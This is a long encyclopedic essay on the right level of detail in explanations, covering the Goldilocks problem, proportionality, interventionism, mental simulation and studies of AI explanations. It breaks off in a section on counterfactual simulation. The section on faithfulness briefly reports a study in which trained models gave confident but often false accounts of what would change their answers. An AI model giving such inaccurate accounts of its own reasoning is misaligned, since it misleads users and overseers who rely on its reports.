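# How much detail an explanation should give: moderate abstraction, mental simulation and explanations from AI systems

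## What the level of detail in an explanation means

An explanation answers a question about why something happened. Philosophers call the event or fact being explained the *explanandum*, and whatever the explanation cites to account for it the *explanans*. If a bridge closes because of a crack in a girder, the closure is the explanandum and the crack is the explanans.

Every event has a causal history with no obvious stopping point, so every explanation leaves most of it out. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy and the social sciences and concluded that people rarely, if ever, expect the complete cause of an event. They select one or two causes and treat those as the explanation.

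How much detail to leave out matters whenever people explain things to each other. It has also become a design decision in artificial intelligence (AI), because a chatbot can explain the same answer in one line or in four pages, and someone has to choose which one the user gets.

### One question, four answers

Suppose that the lights go out in the kitchen of an old house, where a single fuse protects both the lights and the wall sockets. Someone asks why. Here are four true answers:

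1. Something electrical failed.
2. The kettle and the electric heater were running together, they overloaded the circuit, and the fuse blew.
3. At 7:40 a 1,500-watt kettle and a 1,500-watt heater were running together on a 120-volt circuit. They drew 25 amperes through a fuse rated for 15, and the fuse blew.
4. All of answer 3, plus the physics of the fuse. The heat that a current produces in a metal grows with the square of the current, so at 25 amperes the zinc strip inside the fuse heated nearly three times as fast as at 15. The strip could not shed heat at that rate. Its temperature climbed to about 420 degrees Celsius, where zinc melts, and a gap opened. (A complete version would go on to the strip's dimensions and its resistance at each temperature on the way up.)

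Anyone who knows answer 3 can work out answer 2, but not the other way round, and the same is true of each neighbouring pair. Blanchard (2020) uses this test to define abstraction in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*: one explanans is more abstract than another if the second entails the first but the first doesn't entail the second.

Answer 1 is too abstract for the householder to act on, because it fits a power cut or a loose wire equally well. Answer 2 gives a specific factor to change, since the householder can switch the heater off before boiling the kettle. The heater is a *difference-maker*, a factor without which the outcome would not have occurred. Answer 2 is a *moderately abstract* explanation, one that identifies the specific factor that made a difference to the outcome but omits details that did not. Answer 3 is a *concrete* explanation, with exact quantities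 and times. Its figures don't change the remedy, since 22 amperes would have blown the fuse too.

### Four things that "more detail" can mean

Several things change at once between answer 1 and answer 4. Experiments on explanation also often change several things at once, which makes their results hard to compare.

An explanation can become more detailed by describing the same cause more finely, as when "25 amperes" replaces "too much current". It can also add causes, such as the cold night or an electrician's decision decades ago to put the lights and the sockets on one fuse. Both changes count as a loss of abstraction under Blanchard's entailment test, which does not distinguish between them. In *Explainable agency*, a study of how people rate explanations from an automated reasoning system, Blom, Singh and colleagues (2024) measure complexity by counting causes and use "simpler" and "more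 abstract" as equivalents. Their results therefore bear on how many causes an explanation should cite, but not on whether it should give the current in amperes.

Even "fewer causes" is ambiguous, because an explanation can cite fewer causes or leave fewer unexplained. Suppose the cold led someone to turn on the heater and make tea. "The heater and the kettle were both on" cites two causes and explains neither, while "It was cold, so someone turned on both the heater and the kettle" cites three but leaves only the cold unexplained. In *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*, Pacer and Lombrozo call having fewer cited causes node simplicity and having fewer unexplained causes root simplicity, and set the two against each other in four experiments. In the first, people diagnosing invented diseases on an alien planet preferred explanations with fewer unexplained causes. So adding a cause that explains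 the others can make an explanation simpler in the sense that people respond to.

There is some evidence that people treat the grain of an explanation and the number of causes in it alike. Kinney and Lombrozo, in *Building compressed causal models of the world*, distinguish the two with examples such as a toddler's tantrums. A model of the tantrums can include either whether the child napped or for how many minutes, which is a difference in grain. It can also include or omit the time of day, which is a difference in the causes included. Across six studies with 2,364 participants, they found no evidence that people treat the two differently when they trade compactness against information. This is a reason to expect findings about one to apply to the other, at least for people's preferences among causal claims, though they may not apply to what people learn from an explanation.

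Length is also a separate property of an explanation. "25 amperes through a 15-ampere fuse" is both shorter and more precise than "a good deal more current than the fuse could safely carry". In ordinary writing, though, longer explanations tend to contain more causes. Blom and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that the number of causal mechanisms and the length of the text both predict how highly people rate an explanation. That correlation alone doesn't show which of the two the raters were responding to.

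Finally, detail can be irrelevant. If the kettle is blue, saying so makes the answer longer and more specific, but the color has nothing to do with the fuse. Which details are relevant depends on the question. Miller stresses that why-questions are contrastive, meaning that people want to know why one thing happened *rather than* some particular other thing. If the householder wants to know why the kitchen went dark rather than the whole house, the best answer is that the kitchen has its own fuse, and the kettle hardly matters.

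A result about one of these four may not hold for another. For example, if a researcher shows that readers dislike hearing about the colour of the kettle, we still don't know whether they would like to know the number of amperes.

### Mental simulation

*Mental simulation* is working out what happened, will happen or could have happened by running through a specific episode in the mind. Aronowitz and Lombrozo illustrate it with a puzzle in *Learning Through Simulation* (2020). Two cylindrical glasses, one wide and one thin, are equally tall and filled with water to the same level. If someone tips them at the same rate, which spills first? The wide one does, but people often get this wrong. They often find the right answer when they close their eyes, hold out their hands as though gripping the glasses and tilt their hands until the imagined water spills.

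One could also solve the puzzle by observation, filling two real glasses and tipping them, or by inference, drawing the glasses and reasoning about the angle at which the water reaches the rim. Simulation differs in that it produces a particular episode resembling something a person could live through. The episode unfolds in time, usually from somebody's point of view, and the person simulating it may not know why the answer comes out as it does.

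In the kitchen example, simulation would mean imagining the same morning with the heater off. In this version, the kettle goes on and the lights stay lit. Simulation therefore lets a person test whether the heater was a difference-maker.

When people imagine an episode, they leave out many details, and the knowledge they draw on is also incomplete. *Constructing causal stories* reports that, across three experiments, people build simplified mental models, forget or misremember details that were irrelevant to their goal, and then apply their causal story to new situations. This doesn't mean that explanations should give people less detail, because someone has to decide which details are irrelevant, and the person asking for the explanation often can't.

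### The thesis

The thesis is that people who want an explanation look for a middle level of abstraction, that explanations at that level support mental simulation, and that people reject very elaborate ones. Blom and colleagues combine these claims in the discussion of their rating study. They draw on philosophical work for the first two, including Blanchard's argument that the best explanations are neither too detailed nor too abstract. The third comes from their own data, in which people preferred more complex explanations up to a point but responded poorly to the most complex one.

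The parts of the thesis are less closely connected than this suggests. For the link with simulation, Blom and colleagues rely on Aronowitz and Lombrozo's *Abstractive Explanation, Experiential Explanation*, which argues that stories told in chronological order with plenty of concrete detail support simulation. Its example is a person who moved to New Jersey because a friend in a bar mentioned losing her job, which started a period of worry and a search for other work. In the kitchen, the equivalent would be that someone came down cold, switched on the heater, filled the kettle, and a minute later was standing in the dark. None of the four answers above looks much like that. So people might prefer a middle level of abstraction even if another kind of explanation better helped them simulate, and each part of the thesis needs its own evidence.

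### What researchers measure

The evidence comes from four kinds of measurement. Many studies use a *satisfaction rating*, a person's own judgement of how good, complete or convincing an explanation is. Blom and colleagues had participants rate, on a seven-point scale, how much they agreed that they understood why the system had made its prediction and that the explanation was sufficiently detailed, satisfying, complete and trustworthy. The ratings of detail and completeness are nearly judgements of whether anything is missing, and participants made them with a fuller and a sparer version side by side, which probably favours the fuller version. Blom and colleagues acknowledge that they analysed perceived preferences, not whether the explanations helped anyone make a decision.

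Researchers can also have people *choose* between explanations. Pacer and Lombrozo asked participants to pick the most satisfying of three, and another design lets readers decide whether to ask for more. Choosing forces people to compare explanations, whereas a reader who rates them can give all four kitchen answers six out of seven. When readers decide whether to open a long explanation, their choice can also reflect the effort of reading it, which people who rate one have usually already made.

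A third approach is to test performance after an explanation. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) divided 189 people into three equal groups and had them practise choosing the best age for hypothetical Americans to start claiming Social Security, the US public pension. Everyone saw the correct age after each practice problem. One group also received an explanation with useful new information, another received text that looked like an explanation but added nothing useful, and the third received no explanation. All three groups then did ten more problems without help. People who had read the useful explanations made smaller errors than people who had read the empty ones, yet the two groups rated their explanations as equally satisfying. Compared with no explanation, the useful explanations led to significantly higher bonuses for accuracy, but the difference in average error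 fell just short of significance.

*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) likewise reports no significant difference in satisfaction between empty and useful explanations. But empty explanations also did not satisfy people significantly more than no explanation in that study, so the ratings may not have been sensitive enough to show a difference. Both studies varied whether an explanation contained anything useful, not its level of detail, so they are evidence about what ratings can detect.

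The fourth measure, *counterfactual simulatability*, is how well an AI model's explanation of its answer helps a person predict how it will answer a changed question. The person sees the original question, the model's answer and perhaps its explanation, and then makes the prediction. For instance, after seeing the model's answer on whether a cheetah could outrun an ordinary car, the person might predict its answer for a sports car. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found that explanations made such predictions more accurate, both for people and for AI models given the same task, though the size of the gain depended heavily on how the question had changed. They also measured people's confidence in each prediction, separately from its accuracy.

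The measures give different results partly because satisfaction depends on a guess. According to *Explanation Is Effective Because It Is Selective* (Lombrozo and Liquin, 2023), people find explanations more satisfying when they perceive them to support useful learning, and that perception is imperfect. It may guide people well most of the time but still fail when someone writes an explanation to look informative.

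The right level of detail also depends on how much attention people pay to an explanation. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed people photographs of meals and a simulated AI's judgements of their fat content. The AI explained its judgements with either pictures of similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. People asked to predict the AI's decision preferred and trusted the similar meals. People asked to judge the fat content themselves, with the AI's advice, preferred and trusted the ingredient lists, but they caught the AI's mistakes better when they saw the similar meals. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that a prediction task makes people study the explanation, whereas people making a decision can ignore it, and people tend to avoid mental effort when they can. An explanation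 with a level of detail that works well in a prediction test may therefore go unread in ordinary use.

Explanations from AI systems also vary in *faithfulness*, which is whether they describe what actually produced the output. The householder can look at the fuse, but a chatbot's user usually has nothing comparable to check, and a false explanation can be as detailed as a true one. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested models trained to explain their own behaviour, using other AI models in place of human readers. The trained models made confident, specific claims about what would have changed their answers, but these claims were often wrong. Weaker readers predicted better with the explanations than without them, while stronger readers predicted worse.

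## Philosophical arguments for a middle level

### The Goldilocks problem

It is easy to agree that an explanation can be too vague or too specific, and hard to state a principle that picks out the middle. Weatherson, in *Explanation, Idealisation and the Goldilocks Problem*, introduces the difficulty with Sam, who is vomiting in the bathroom. Three things are true of the hours before:

1. Sam swallowed either a carton of raw eggs or a bottle of vodka.
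2. It was the eggs that Sam swallowed.
3. Sam swallowed the eggs, which someone had bought at midday.

Weatherson's intuition is that statement 2 is the best explanation, statement 1 is too weak and statement 3 is too strong. The Goldilocks problem is to explain why statement 2 is better than the other two.

The obvious principles for choosing a level of detail favor either too little or too much. One possible principle is that an explanation improves when it drops anything that could have been different without changing the outcome. This excludes the midday purchase, because Sam would have vomited whatever time someone had bought the eggs. But it also excludes the eggs, because vodka without eggs would have made Sam vomit too, so statement 1 comes out best. A preference for explanations that cover more cases also favors statement 1, which fits people who have only been drinking. Requiring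 an explanation to place the event as exactly as possible in its causal history favors statement 3.

The same puzzle arises in economics. Four petrol stations on one corner charge the same price, and the usual explanation assumes that customers can learn every price at no cost. This is false, since the stations would not need such large price signs if it were true. Weatherson follows the philosopher Michael Strevens in reading the assumption loosely, as the claim that learning the prices costs very little. That leaves the question of why "very little" explains the matching prices better than the exact cost would.

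### Yablo's pigeon

Most of the debate has used a simpler case, from a 1992 paper by the philosopher Stephen Yablo. A pigeon trained to peck at targets of any shade of red, and at no others, sees a scarlet target and pecks. It is true that the pigeon pecked because the target was scarlet, and also true that it pecked because the target was red, but the second explanation seems better.

Yablo's explanation is that a cause should be *proportional* to its effect, with enough detail to account for it and no more. Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, gives Yablo's exact definition, which consists of two tests. Take a property that might be the cause, such as being red:

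- If a more general property (being coloured) had been present without this one, the effect would not have occurred.
- If this property had been present without some more specific version of it (being scarlet), the effect would still have occurred.

Within the range of colours, red is the middle level, and it passes both of Yablo's tests. The pigeon would have ignored a coloured target that wasn't red, and it would have pecked at a red target that wasn't scarlet, such as a crimson one. For the same reasons, "coloured" fails the test about more specific properties and scarlet fails the test about more general ones.

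Suppose this pigeon also pecks when someone tickles it or offers it food. Then a third answer is true, that it pecked because it saw something red, was tickled or was offered food. By the entailment test, this answer is more abstract than "red", just as "red" is more abstract than "scarlet". It is a bad explanation, but Yablo's definition doesn't obviously rule it out. If "red, tickled or offered food" counts as a more general version of "red", then "red" itself fails the definition, since a tickled pigeon would have pecked without any red target.

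### Explanations as information about changes

The most developed argument for a middle level of detail comes from *interventionism*, Woodward's theory of causation. An intervention changes one factor from outside, overriding whatever normally controls it and leaving the rest of the system alone. One factor causes another if some intervention on the first would change the second. Explaining an outcome then means identifying interventions that would have changed it.

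Blanchard writes the pigeon case with variables. Let *Red* be 1 if the target is red and 0 if it is some other colour, and let *Peck* be 1 if the pigeon pecks and 0 if it doesn't. The explanation "it pecked because the target was red" becomes:

*Red* = 1 and *Peck* = *Red*

The left-hand part gives what actually happened. The equation describes how *Peck* depends on *Red*, so if an intervention had set *Red* to 0, *Peck* would have been 0 as well. An explanation of this form is *minimally adequate* if both parts are true and at least one change to the cause would have changed the outcome.

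That is a low bar, and "scarlet" can clear it as well. So Woodward added a proportionality principle in 2010. A good explanation conveys accurate information about the conditions under which the outcome would have been different, and it conveys only that, so it doesn't distinguish between states of the cause that make no difference to the effect. (Philosophers of science have since restated proportionality in terms of information theory.) Whether "scarlet" meets this standard depends on what one contrasts it with:

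- *Scarlet rather than any other colour.* This implies that the pigeon would have ignored a crimson target, which is false.
- *Scarlet, on a full chart of shades, with a note of which ones make the pigeon peck.* Everything on the chart is true, but it separates scarlet from crimson although the pigeon treats them alike.
- *Scarlet rather than cyan.* This is true, and it contains no idle distinctions. Scarlet makes the pigeon peck and cyan doesn't.

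The contrast with cyan therefore passes, although it looks no better than the other two.

### The overshooting objection

Franklin-Hall (2014) bases an objection on that gap in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*. One can describe the cause of any event in as much detail as one likes and still satisfy the proportionality principle, by pairing that cause with a single alternative that would have prevented the event. The principle as written therefore gives no reason to prefer "red" to "scarlet".

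The natural fix is to require *exhaustivity*, meaning that the explanation should cover all the circumstances in which the outcome would or wouldn't have occurred. "Scarlet rather than cyan" leaves out green, purple and crimson, while "red rather than not red" covers them all. Woodward had hinted at something like this when he complained that "scarlet" doesn't give the full range of conditions for pecking.

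But an explanation can be more exhaustive than *Red*. Let *Full* be 1 if the pigeon sees a red target or gets a tickle or food, and 0 if none of these happens. Then *Full* = 1 and *Peck* = *Full*. This explanation has no idle distinctions either, and it covers more circumstances than *Red* does, so it is the best of these explanations by the repaired standard. The same problem arises widely, because nearly any event could have come about in several ways. Ecologists might explain a fall in the number of rabbits by a rise in the number of foxes. The exhaustive explanation is that there were more foxes, or a flood, or hunters, or rabbit influenza, or an earthquake that collapsed the warrens. Franklin-Hall says such explanations suffer from "explanatory hypoxia", because they are so abstract that they contain almost nothing about what happened.

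She also considers whether stability might offset exhaustivity and favor a level around "red". A causal relationship is more *stable* the fewer background conditions it needs. Red targets make the pigeon peck only if there is light and its visual nerves are intact. The longer list is less stable because it needs those conditions plus whatever tickling and feeding require. But stability and exhaustivity need not balance around "red", because someone can write the background conditions into the cause itself: a red target in good light with working nerves, or a tickle with everything that tickling needs, and so on. The resulting explanation is unwieldy, but it is as exhaustive and as stable as an explanation can be.

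Franklin-Hall attributes the problem to interventionism's counting anything with at least two possible values as a variable. An interventionist could restrict variables to properties that are in some sense natural, but Woodward wants a theory without such metaphysical commitments. An interventionist could also restrict them to things that people can actually manipulate, which would bring human interests into the theory.

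### Why "red" beats the longer list

Blanchard thinks interventionism needs neither restriction. He begins his reply by asking why an interventionist should care about exhaustivity.

One could explain the pigeon's pecking by saying that the target was "red" or that it was "scarlet rather than cyan". Anyone who knows that the pigeon pecked because the target was red, and would not have pecked at any other colour, can work out that it would have ignored a cyan or green target but still pecked at a crimson one. "Red" therefore includes all the information in "scarlet rather than cyan", as well as information about other colours. If the purpose of an explanation is to identify changes that would have altered the outcome, "red" is more explanatory.

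The same argument does not justify replacing "red" with "red or tickled or fed". The longer answer does add that the pigeon wouldn't have pecked if someone had removed the red target and made sure that nobody tickled or fed it. But we can no longer infer that changing the target's colour alone would have stopped the pecking, because somebody might have tickled the pigeon, and then repainting the target would have made no difference.

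Blanchard rejects the objection that changing the target's colour counts as an intervention on *Full*. The change would have brought *Full* down to 0, because nobody in fact tickled or fed the pigeon. But Blanchard argues that an intervention has to take complete control of the variable, and repainting the target leaves the tickling and feeding to whatever normally determines them.

This reflects a difference between two ways an explanation can cover more circumstances. Crimson, cyan and scarlet are *alternatives*, since a target of one colour can't also be another, whereas tickling is *distinct* from colour, since any combination of the two is possible. Blanchard revises exhaustivity so that an explanation gets credit only for covering alternatives to the circumstances its rival mentions. "Red" then beats "scarlet rather than cyan", but the revised criterion doesn't decide between "red"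 and the longer answer.

The comparison so far is undecided, so Blanchard supports the middle level with a further principle he calls Specificity. If an explanation amounts to "A or B or C" but only a change to A would have altered the outcome, it is better to cite A alone, because mentioning B and C suggests that changing them might also have worked. For example, "red or tickled or fed" suggests that stopping a tickle might have altered the outcome, when no tickle took place. Specificity doesn't favour "scarlet" over "red", though. "Red" can be read as "scarlet or some other red", but which red it was makes no practical difference, since changing the target to a colour that isn't red would have worked either way.

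The two principles give sensible results elsewhere. Suppose Suzy breaks a window by throwing a rock at 3.8 metres per second, and any speed over 3 metres per second would have broken it. "She threw it faster than 3 metres per second" is a better explanation than the exact speed, according to the revised exhaustivity principle. It is also better than "she threw it faster than 3 metres per second or a bomb went off nearby", according to Specificity.

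The phrase "a red stimulus" leaves open whether the pigeon saw a tile, somebody's shirt or something else, which looks like a defect by Specificity. Blanchard answers that the phrase refers to the particular object the pigeon saw, whatever it was. But he allows that if two laboratory workers both know there is a red triangle and a red square in the room, one should tell the other that it was the triangle. The right level of detail then depends on what the listener already knows. The case against the longer answer also rests partly on what it "suggests", which is hard to separate from how a listener would take it.

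Blanchard restricts the argument to particular events. If someone asks why pigeons peck in general, he thinks it is appropriate to list all the ways pecking can happen.

### What remains in dispute

Woodward's reply to Franklin-Hall also relies on the tickling being distinct from the colour, but he is mainly concerned with general causal relationships. He would draw the pigeon's situation as a diagram with separate arrows to pecking from red targets, tickling and electrical stimulation of the brain (another of Franklin-Hall's triggers). If someone blindfolds the pigeon, the arrow from red targets disappears but tickling still causes pecking. Combining the three causes into one variable leaves a single arrow, which can't represent this change. Woodward counts combining them as a failure of proportionality because it hides some of what pecking depends on.

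To make this work, he revises the principle so that an explanation is better the more fully it shows the pattern of dependence. He drops the ban on idle distinctions because of an example from the philosophers Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober. Suppose that Y depends on X, and that Y is 6 both when X is 3 and when X is 22. If X is in fact 3, it would be odd to insist that "X was 3 or 22" explains Y better than "X was 3".

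Without the ban, however, the full chart of shades is just as good as "red". Woodward accepts this. The chart is less economical, but it gets the dependence right, and he thinks proportionality *permits* the coarser description but does not require it. Blanchard isn't entirely convinced that Woodward had to concede this, and still leans towards ranking "red" above the chart. Woodward's concession is a large one for the thesis that people look for a middle level. If he is right, someone who gives more detail than necessary has wasted words but hasn't given a worse explanation.

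Woodward's condition for using the coarser description is *conditional irrelevance*. Shade matters to the pigeon, but once we fix whether the target is red, further changes of shade make no difference to whether it pecks. Something similar almost holds for a gas, where temperature and a few other large-scale quantities capture nearly everything about the molecules' positions and speeds that affects the gas's large-scale behaviour. Where this relationship holds, we lose nothing by using the coarser description. Whether it holds depends on the system being explained, so no one can tell from the wording of an explanation. Woodward concedes that complete irrelevance may not be common.

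He compares only explanations that somebody can actually produce. In the mid-1950s the physicist Richard Feynman said that he didn't understand why superconductivity occurred, although he had helped to create the theory that governs the electrons involved. An explanation that existed only in principle didn't help him. John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer later won a Nobel Prize for producing an actual explanation.

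These arguments don't address how much detail to give about a mechanism. Franklin-Hall points out that proportionality compares finer and coarser descriptions of the same cause, such as a car's exact speed and its being over 30 miles per hour. It doesn't compare "pressing the pedal made the car accelerate" with an account of what the engine parts did. She argues that interventionism plainly favours the engine account, because it answers every question about changes that the pedal account answers, and others too. Similarly, the figure of 25 amperes may add nothing to the explanation of the blown fuse, but the physics of the zinc strip lets us work out what a thicker strip or a different metal would have done. An argument for leaving out exact quantities therefore doesn't justify leaving out the mechanism, or support the claim that people are right to reject elaborate explanations.

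### Improvement or compromise

Everyone in this debate agrees that people have to leave details out of explanations, but not on whether this improves an explanation or only saves effort.

Strevens thinks that removing redundant detail improves an explanation. On his account, as Weatherson sets it out, an explanation is an argument whose steps follow the causal process that led to the event. One starts with a full description of the conditions and weakens it bit by bit, for as long as the event still follows from it. Any detail that can be removed in this way is redundant, such as the time at which someone bought Sam's eggs.

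Strevens stops the process before it reaches "eggs or vodka" by requiring the remaining causal routes to be *cohesive*, meaning that they form one connected set. Throws of a brick at speeds from 5 to 30 miles per hour form a connected set, since each throw differs only slightly from the next. "Either Billy or Suzy threw it" gives two separate clusters with nothing in between, and so does "eggs or vodka". Blanchard objects that cutting whatever was unnecessary leads all the way to the disjunctive answer, but that objection applies to the cutting rule without the cohesion requirement.

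Weatherson worries that cohesion also blocks good explanations. When the US government auctioned rights to drill for oil in the Gulf of Mexico, firms that held a neighbouring tract made large profits on average, while other firms roughly broke even. Economists explain this with a simple game. One bidder knows what the tract is worth, on a scale from 0 to 1, and bids half of that. The other doesn't know and bids at random between 0 and 0.5. If the uninformed bidder bids 0.3, they win only when the tract is worth less than 0.6. Such tracts are worth 0.3 on average, so the uninformed bidder breaks even on average.

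The explanation works if firms bid as the game predicts, whether they do so because they reason perfectly, because they fear that their plans will leak, or because firms that bid otherwise have gone out of business. These causal routes are so different that they probably don't form a connected set in the physical sense Strevens intends. If they don't, his theory rules out what looks like a good explanation.

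The opposing view is that leaving out detail is a practical compromise. David Lewis held that the statement that includes the midday purchase is the best explanation of Sam's state, even if we have practical reasons to offer the shorter one. Franklin-Hall cites Peter Railton for the similar view that explanations in terms of minds, markets or foxes are genuine but always less explanatory than ones in terms of microphysics.

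The two views disagree about what would be best for a listener who could take in any amount of information without effort or confusion. For Lewis and Railton, every further true detail about the causes would improve the explanation, while for Strevens the detail about midday would still make it worse. Extra information takes real listeners effort and can confuse them, so a preference for short explanations fits both views. Some of the rating experiments described below have found a preference for detail that makes no difference, which counts against Strevens's rule as a description of what people want.

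### The listener's decision

Strevens compares the conventions of communication to the atmosphere's distortion of starlight, which astronomers study only to see the stars more clearly. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, start from the conventions instead. They treat an explanation as something a speaker does for a listener who has a choice to make. They measure how good it is as the listener's expected payoff after hearing it minus their expected payoff without it, a difference that can be negative.

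Their example is a thatched house that burned down during a drought. Bob, who lives nearby and also has a thatched roof, asks why. He knows about the thatch and the drought but not how fires start, so he considers four possibilities equally likely: only thatch matters, only drought matters, both are needed, or either is enough. Replacing his roof scores 0 in all four cases, while keeping it scores 1 if only drought matters and −1 otherwise.

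In fact it takes both a thatched roof and a drought, so Alice can truthfully give either as the reason. Each answer rules out one of Bob's four possibilities, so the two are equally informative, but they are not equally useful. Keeping the roof has an expected score of −0.5 before Alice speaks, −1 after she mentions the thatch, and about −0.33 after she mentions the drought.

A perfectly rational Bob would replace the roof in all three cases. But the model also allows for people who choose imperfectly and are more likely to pick an option the better it is than the others. If the parameter for how reliably Bob chooses is set to 1 and he takes Alice's words literally, his chance of replacing the roof is 62 percent before she speaks, 73 percent after she mentions the thatch and 58 percent after she mentions the drought. In this version, the explanation about the drought is true but leaves him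 slightly worse off than if she had said nothing.

The same approach gives a new reason for preferring "red" in the pigeon case. Suppose Bob wants to show off the pigeon and is deciding whether to buy scarlet, crimson or blue targets. He knows that scarlet works. If Alice says "because it was red", he can infer that crimson works too. He can also infer that blue doesn't, since otherwise she would have said "because it was coloured". If she says "because it was scarlet", he will wrongly infer, by the same reasoning, that only scarlet works. The unnecessary detail misleads him as well as wasting his time, because listeners assume that a speaker who mentions a detail had a reason to.

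Harding and colleagues deal with brevity separately, by giving each message a penalty for the effort of producing and understanding it. A longer answer is worth giving if it improves the listener's decision by more than the added penalty. For example, suppose Bob's two flatmates have both been drinking his milk, and he wants to confront whoever is responsible. Naming both is better than naming one, unless the penalty for the longer sentence is very large. When the speaker doesn't know what the listener is deciding, Harding and colleagues substitute a general-purpose task, in which the listener chooses one factor to change and scores a point in each possible situation where changing it would reverse the outcome.

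On this account, no level is best for everyone. The demonstration favours "red" because Harding and colleagues gave Bob a decision that depends on exactly which colours work. A photographer who needs the pigeon to keep still for an hour would find the list that includes tickling and food more useful, though Blanchard ranks it below "red". Blanchard's ranking still holds for somebody who wants to know what single change would have stopped this particular peck. Once the purpose is fixed, the arguments show that one level is better than another, whichever level most people prefer. However, the model's results rely heavily on simplifying assumptions. Its speakers know all the relevant causes and want only to be useful, and its listeners face a few possibilities with known payoffs.

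The philosophers offer little evidence beyond their own reactions about which explanations people prefer. Weatherson says openly that he is reporting his intuitions when he ranks the three statements about Sam. Even if everyone shared those intuitions, it wouldn't be clear which feature of the statements they were responding to. "It saw something red, or someone tickled it, or someone fed it" is more abstract than "it saw something red", but it is also longer and clumsier, and it sounds like the answer of somebody who doesn't know what happened.

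## What mental simulation needs from an explanation

The idea that explanations help people imagine events comes mainly from Aronowitz and Lombrozo. The philosophers' case for "red" over "scarlet" doesn't depend on anyone picturing a pigeon, and most of those philosophers would want to remove detail from the kind of explanation that Aronowitz and Lombrozo credit with this benefit.

### Principles and stories

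Aronowitz and Lombrozo contrast the story of the friend in the bar with another answer to why the person moved to New Jersey: the recession had raised unemployment in Michigan while the person's industry was growing on the East Coast. They call this answer an *abstractive* explanation because it connects the move to general facts. The story is an *experiential* explanation, whose parts are connected by dimensions of ordinary experience, such as time, place, the senses or emotion, rather than by a general principle.

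Experiential explanations tolerate detail better than abstractive ones. Mentioning the bar doesn't harm the story, but adding that one heard about the recession in a bar makes the abstractive answer worse. The two kinds also differ in structure, and a story can have very little detail. Someone who says that they were angry at first, then sad, and then saw that it was a good thing mentions no place, sights or sounds. Aronowitz and Lombrozo still count that as a perfectly good experiential explanation. They defend story structure and concrete detail together, and leave open what an explanation with only one of them would do.

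Their main example is a woman who turns up to a beach wedding in a bathing suit and finds the other guests in formal clothes. Anyone who imagines being in her place will conclude that she felt embarrassed. If we instead say that she recognised a false belief that had led her to violate a social norm in public, the description is still accurate, but her embarrassment is much less obvious.

From cases like this they draw a principle they call *isomorphic input*. People simulate more often, and reach more reliable conclusions, when the information they start from resembles the experience they are simulating. A vivid description might also set off a simulation, but an explanation has the advantage that the why-question already determines which episode to imagine. Readers imagine the moment when the woman sees the other guests to understand her embarrassment, but they would need to imagine an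 earlier moment to understand why she was looking forward to the day.

Aronowitz and Lombrozo describe the evidence for the principle as "compelling but indirect", and the studies they cite support rather different claims. In one, hearing that a road "runs through" a valley produced more of the eye movements that go with imagining motion than hearing that it "is in" the valley. The two sentences report nearly the same fact at nearly the same length, so the result shows that a verb can prompt people to imagine movement but is not evidence that more detail does.

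Other studies found that readers remember the gist of concrete texts better than that of abstract ones, and that evidence is more persuasive when it keeps the order of events. But these studies measured memory and persuasion rather than simulation, and a well-ordered story can persuade people of something false. Simulation clearly helped in two other lines of research. People solve some mechanical puzzles, like the one with the tilted glasses, more accurately when they imagine performing the action, and expert pianists who practised a piece in their heads improved about as much as those who practised at a keyboard. However, none of the studies on puzzles or pianists varied how an explanation was worded.

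Aronowitz and Lombrozo accept that simulation can be inaccurate. They say that concrete and emotional material may make decisions worse, and that imagining another person's state of mind can seem reliable even when it is shallow.

### Stories that outlast a theory

Their second argument for experiential explanations is about what happens when the background theory changes, not about simulation. Their example is the patient H.M., who lost the ability to form lasting new memories after brain surgery. When William Scoville and Brenda Milner described him in 1957, researchers doubted that memory had a particular location in the brain.

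Scoville and Milner gave two explanations of H.M.'s case. The abstractive one linked his memory loss to damage in and around the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain. The experiential one described the damage and his behaviour through a series of particular findings. For example, he seemed fairly normal to a casual observer, but his difficulties were obvious to his family after they moved house. Later work showed that damage outside the hippocampal area accounted for many of his problems. The abstractive explanation from 1957 is now mainly of historical interest, but the case still helps to explain how memory depends on the brain, and researchers have retold it under several later theories.

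Aronowitz and Lombrozo claim that a story that makes sense under both the old theory and the new one lets people compare the two on a single question. They reject the idea that stories are evidence from outside any theory, because whoever tells a story has chosen the episode and many of the details with some theory in mind.

This is an argument for keeping details that, as far as anyone knows, made no difference, because a later theory may need some of them and the person writing the explanation can't tell which ones. It applies better to case histories and accident reports than to an answer that someone will use once and forget. It also conflicts with the rule that a good explanation drops whatever was irrelevant to the outcome.

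### Whether moderate abstraction aids simulation

Blom and colleagues cite Aronowitz and Lombrozo together with Blanchard for the claim that moderately abstract explanations help people simulate, but neither paper makes that claim. Blanchard argues from interventions. Aronowitz and Lombrozo read him that way too, and in a note they describe the value he appeals to as understanding all the ways we might intervene. They mention the Goldilocks problem only as a reason why some abstractive explanations are more abstract than others, and don't connect it to simulation.

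The wedding example counts somewhat against the claim. "She recognised a false belief that led her to violate a norm in public" leaves out the bathing suit and the beach, and it is the version that fails to convey embarrassment. One could reply that this description is far too abstract to count as moderate. "She was badly underdressed and everyone could see it" lies in between, and it probably conveys the embarrassment well. Aronowitz and Lombrozo compare only the two extremes, so their argument neither supports nor rules out a middle level.

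A weaker reading of the two papers is defensible. The kind of explanation Blanchard favours identifies a change that would have altered the outcome, and imagining that change is one way to work out its effect. People might therefore learn what to simulate from a moderately abstract explanation, even if a story gives them better material for the simulation. Aronowitz and Lombrozo suggest something close to this at the end of their paper, where they list a possible link between experiential structure and intervention as a question for later work.

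### Counterfactual simulation

Psychologists who model causal judgement have explained half of that link. On a view described in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, people judge whether something was a cause by imagining the events without it, as the householder could do to check the heater. A *counterfactual simulation model* uses this idea to predict what people will say.

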